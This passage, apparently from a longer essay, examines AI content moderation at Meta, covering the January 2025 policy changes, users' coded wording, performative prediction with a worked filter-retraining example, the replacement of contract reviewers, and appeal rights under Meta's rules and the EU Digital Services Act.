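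The effect of a changed target is much harder to isolate in Meta's January 2025 changes than in the retrained health-cost scores, because Meta changed its rules, its thresholds and its way of finding posts at the same time. According to Platformer's *Inside Meta's dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people*, Meta made the adjustment by having engineers alter the automated systems and by giving staff and contractors new guidance, which included examples of dehumanising statements about transgender people that they should now leave up. A language model could follow a rewritten policy sooner than an older classifier. But if its training data include decisions from before January 2025, it learns the old rule from them.

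The case also supports the power explanation more directly than the toxicity classifiers do, because Meta chose the new target deliberately. Platformer reported that Meta wanted to moderate less and to bring its policies closer to those of the incoming Trump administration. The people whom others could now insult had no say. Other users benefited because wrongful removals fell. They probably included some speakers of African American English, whose harmless posts older classifiers flagged too often. Evidence that a powerful company chose a rule for its own reasons therefore does not show whether the rule was worse for everyone else.

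### Users who change their wording

Moderation also changes what people write. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) describes users who write "unalived" for "killed" and "seggs" for "sex" because they believe platforms keep a secret list of forbidden words. Their behaviour shapes the algorithms whether or not the belief is correct. Many of them break no rule. Someone describing a friend's suicide may write "unalived" for fear that the platform will hide the post.

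Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, found a similar habit in captions on Chinese videos. Creators whose videos carried embedded ads altered fewer words overall, but more on a few topics the platform had explicitly warned about. Zhao argues that the practice gets around perceived moderation but also reinforces restrictive norms, because people who see others avoiding a word learn to avoid it too.

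Writers who disguise their wording to evade moderation risk not being understood. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven language models on 700 examples of increasingly disguised wording and found that the more disguised a term was, the harder it was to detect and to understand. The study used models in place of human readers and covered only English misinformation about COVID-19. Meta says its new systems can keep up with changing code words, slang and emoji meanings. If they do, people who want to evade them will have to write in ways that fewer of their readers understand.

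*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a general theory of systems like this. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the data it is about. In the paper's example, a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining the model, but the new model changes the data again.

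A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that its own use produces gives the same model back. In symbols, a model with settings θₛ is stable if

θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₛ)

Here *D*(θₛ) is the data that appear while the platform uses the model θₛ, *Z* is one example from those data, and ℓ measures how wrong a model is about that example. Under the formula, θₛ must have the lowest average error of all possible models θ on the data that θₛ produced.

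Suppose a filter estimates the chance that a post containing a certain word breaks the rules. With no filter, 60% of such posts do. Abusive users switch to other words more often as the filter's estimate rises, so if the estimate is *p*, the share of posts containing the word that break the rules is 0.6 − 0.5*p*.

1. In the first round, engineers train the filter on old posts, and it learns an estimate of 60%. Once it is in use, abusive users start leaving the word behind, and the share falls to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.
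2. In the second round, engineers retrain the filter on the new posts, and its estimate drops to 30%. The word is now safer to use, so some abusive users come back, and the share rises to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 45%.

The next two estimates are 45% and 37.5%, and later ones close in on 40%. At 40% the filter is stable, because 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. But if users reacted twice as strongly, the share would be 0.6 − *p*, and the estimate would alternate between 60% and 0% with each retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure is well-behaved. They also showed that it can fail to settle if any of these conditions is missing.

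A stable filter is accurate about the posts that remain, but the users who stopped using the word may be just as abusive in other words. A stable filter also may not have the smallest error. In the example, a filter that estimated 42.5% would have a very slightly lower squared error than the stable one, even though only 38.75% of the posts would then break the rules. By overstating the risk, it would drive away a little more abuse, and the remaining posts would be easier to predict.

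Ordinary retraining fits each new filter to the data the last one produced, without accounting for how the new one will affect users. A procedure that searched for the 42.5% filter would have to account for the effects of the filter's own outputs, which is close to what Butlin requires of an agent. Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem of this kind can be recast as reinforcement learning. Training a filter on reviewers' past decisions does not account for the effects of its outputs. The moderation system alters its surroundings, but the only planning in this example was by users responding to the filter.

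### The reviewers who supplied the training data

Meta has long relied on contractors to review posts. The Tech Portal describes tens of thousands working for outside firms in countries including the United States, India, Spain and the Philippines. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms. Dupré adds that Meta outsourced moderation to Kenya to cut costs, and that critics called Sama, its longtime partner there, a sweatshop that mistreated poorly paid staff who spent their days viewing some of the most disturbing material on the internet.

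The models were trained on human reviewers' decisions, and contractors are now the first to lose their jobs. According to heise online, the Financial Times's sources said the change would save Meta billions of dollars and was mainly meant to help pay for the company's investment in AI. Meta denies this and points to quality. A company could honestly want a system that is both cheaper and more accurate, but the savings still go to Meta while the reviewers bear much of the burden. Aswad and colleagues count sparing people from the worst material among the benefits of AI moderation, and that benefit is substantial. Whether a former reviewer is better off depends on what other work is available.

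Replacing reviewers may also make the models harder to correct. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proved that when a model strongly influences its own future data, repeated retraining can still move towards a *stable signal*, a part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, if engineers add a suitable penalty on large predictions. He also applied the idea to language models trained on a mixture of real and model-generated data.

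In moderation, fresh human decisions could serve as the stable signal. Suppose careful reviewers would remove 20% of a certain kind of joke, but a model removes 60%. If half of the labels for the next round come from people and half from the model's own verdicts, the retrained model will remove 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%, which halves the excess in one round. If only a tenth of the labels come from people, it will remove 56%, and halving the excess will take seven rounds. With no human labels, the error would never shrink. Meta has not said how much it trains on the models' own verdicts, but as it automates more reviews, it will increasingly have to arrange human ones deliberately.

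Appeals are a natural source of human decisions, but they are skewed because most come from people who think a platform wrongly removed their post. Training on these decisions can make a model remove less of what people contest, but appeals contain few examples of abuse that the model missed.

### What users can appeal

A Waymo car asks a remote worker for help when it is unsure, but on Facebook the user generally has to ask. Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Users can also appeal the removal of a single post, but Meta doesn't promise that a person will decide the appeal. Meta employees said that reaching someone who can reverse a decision has become much harder, even for users who know somebody at the company.

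Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae cautions that these are only the cases one organisation could document, and that they don't prove the decisions were wrong or that AI made them. Across all platforms, users reported appealing in 296 incidents. The group had evidence of a reply in 98 of these, and nobody knows whether a person wrote those replies. Because so few appeals had a documented reply, the number of restored posts is also a poor measure of accuracy. Meta reported that appeals and restorations both fell in early 2025, which could mean that it made fewer mistakes or that users gave up on appealing.

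In June 2026 the Oversight Board recommended that Meta give clearer explanations to people who lose their accounts and have humans review difficult appeals. Meta answers every recommendation publicly but does not have to accept any. By the end of 2025 it had answered 326 and committed to 80% of them, counting those whose feasibility it had only agreed to explore.

Users in the European Union have firmer rights under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law. A large platform must give its reasons when it removes a post or makes it less visible, or when it suspends an account. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision entirely to automated systems. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the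 platform.

An appeal of this kind mostly tests whether Meta applied its rules correctly. A gay user in Madrid can complain that Meta left up a post calling her mentally ill, and Meta must involve a person in answering her. But if the post is legal, that person can reply that Meta's rules have allowed such posts since January 2025.
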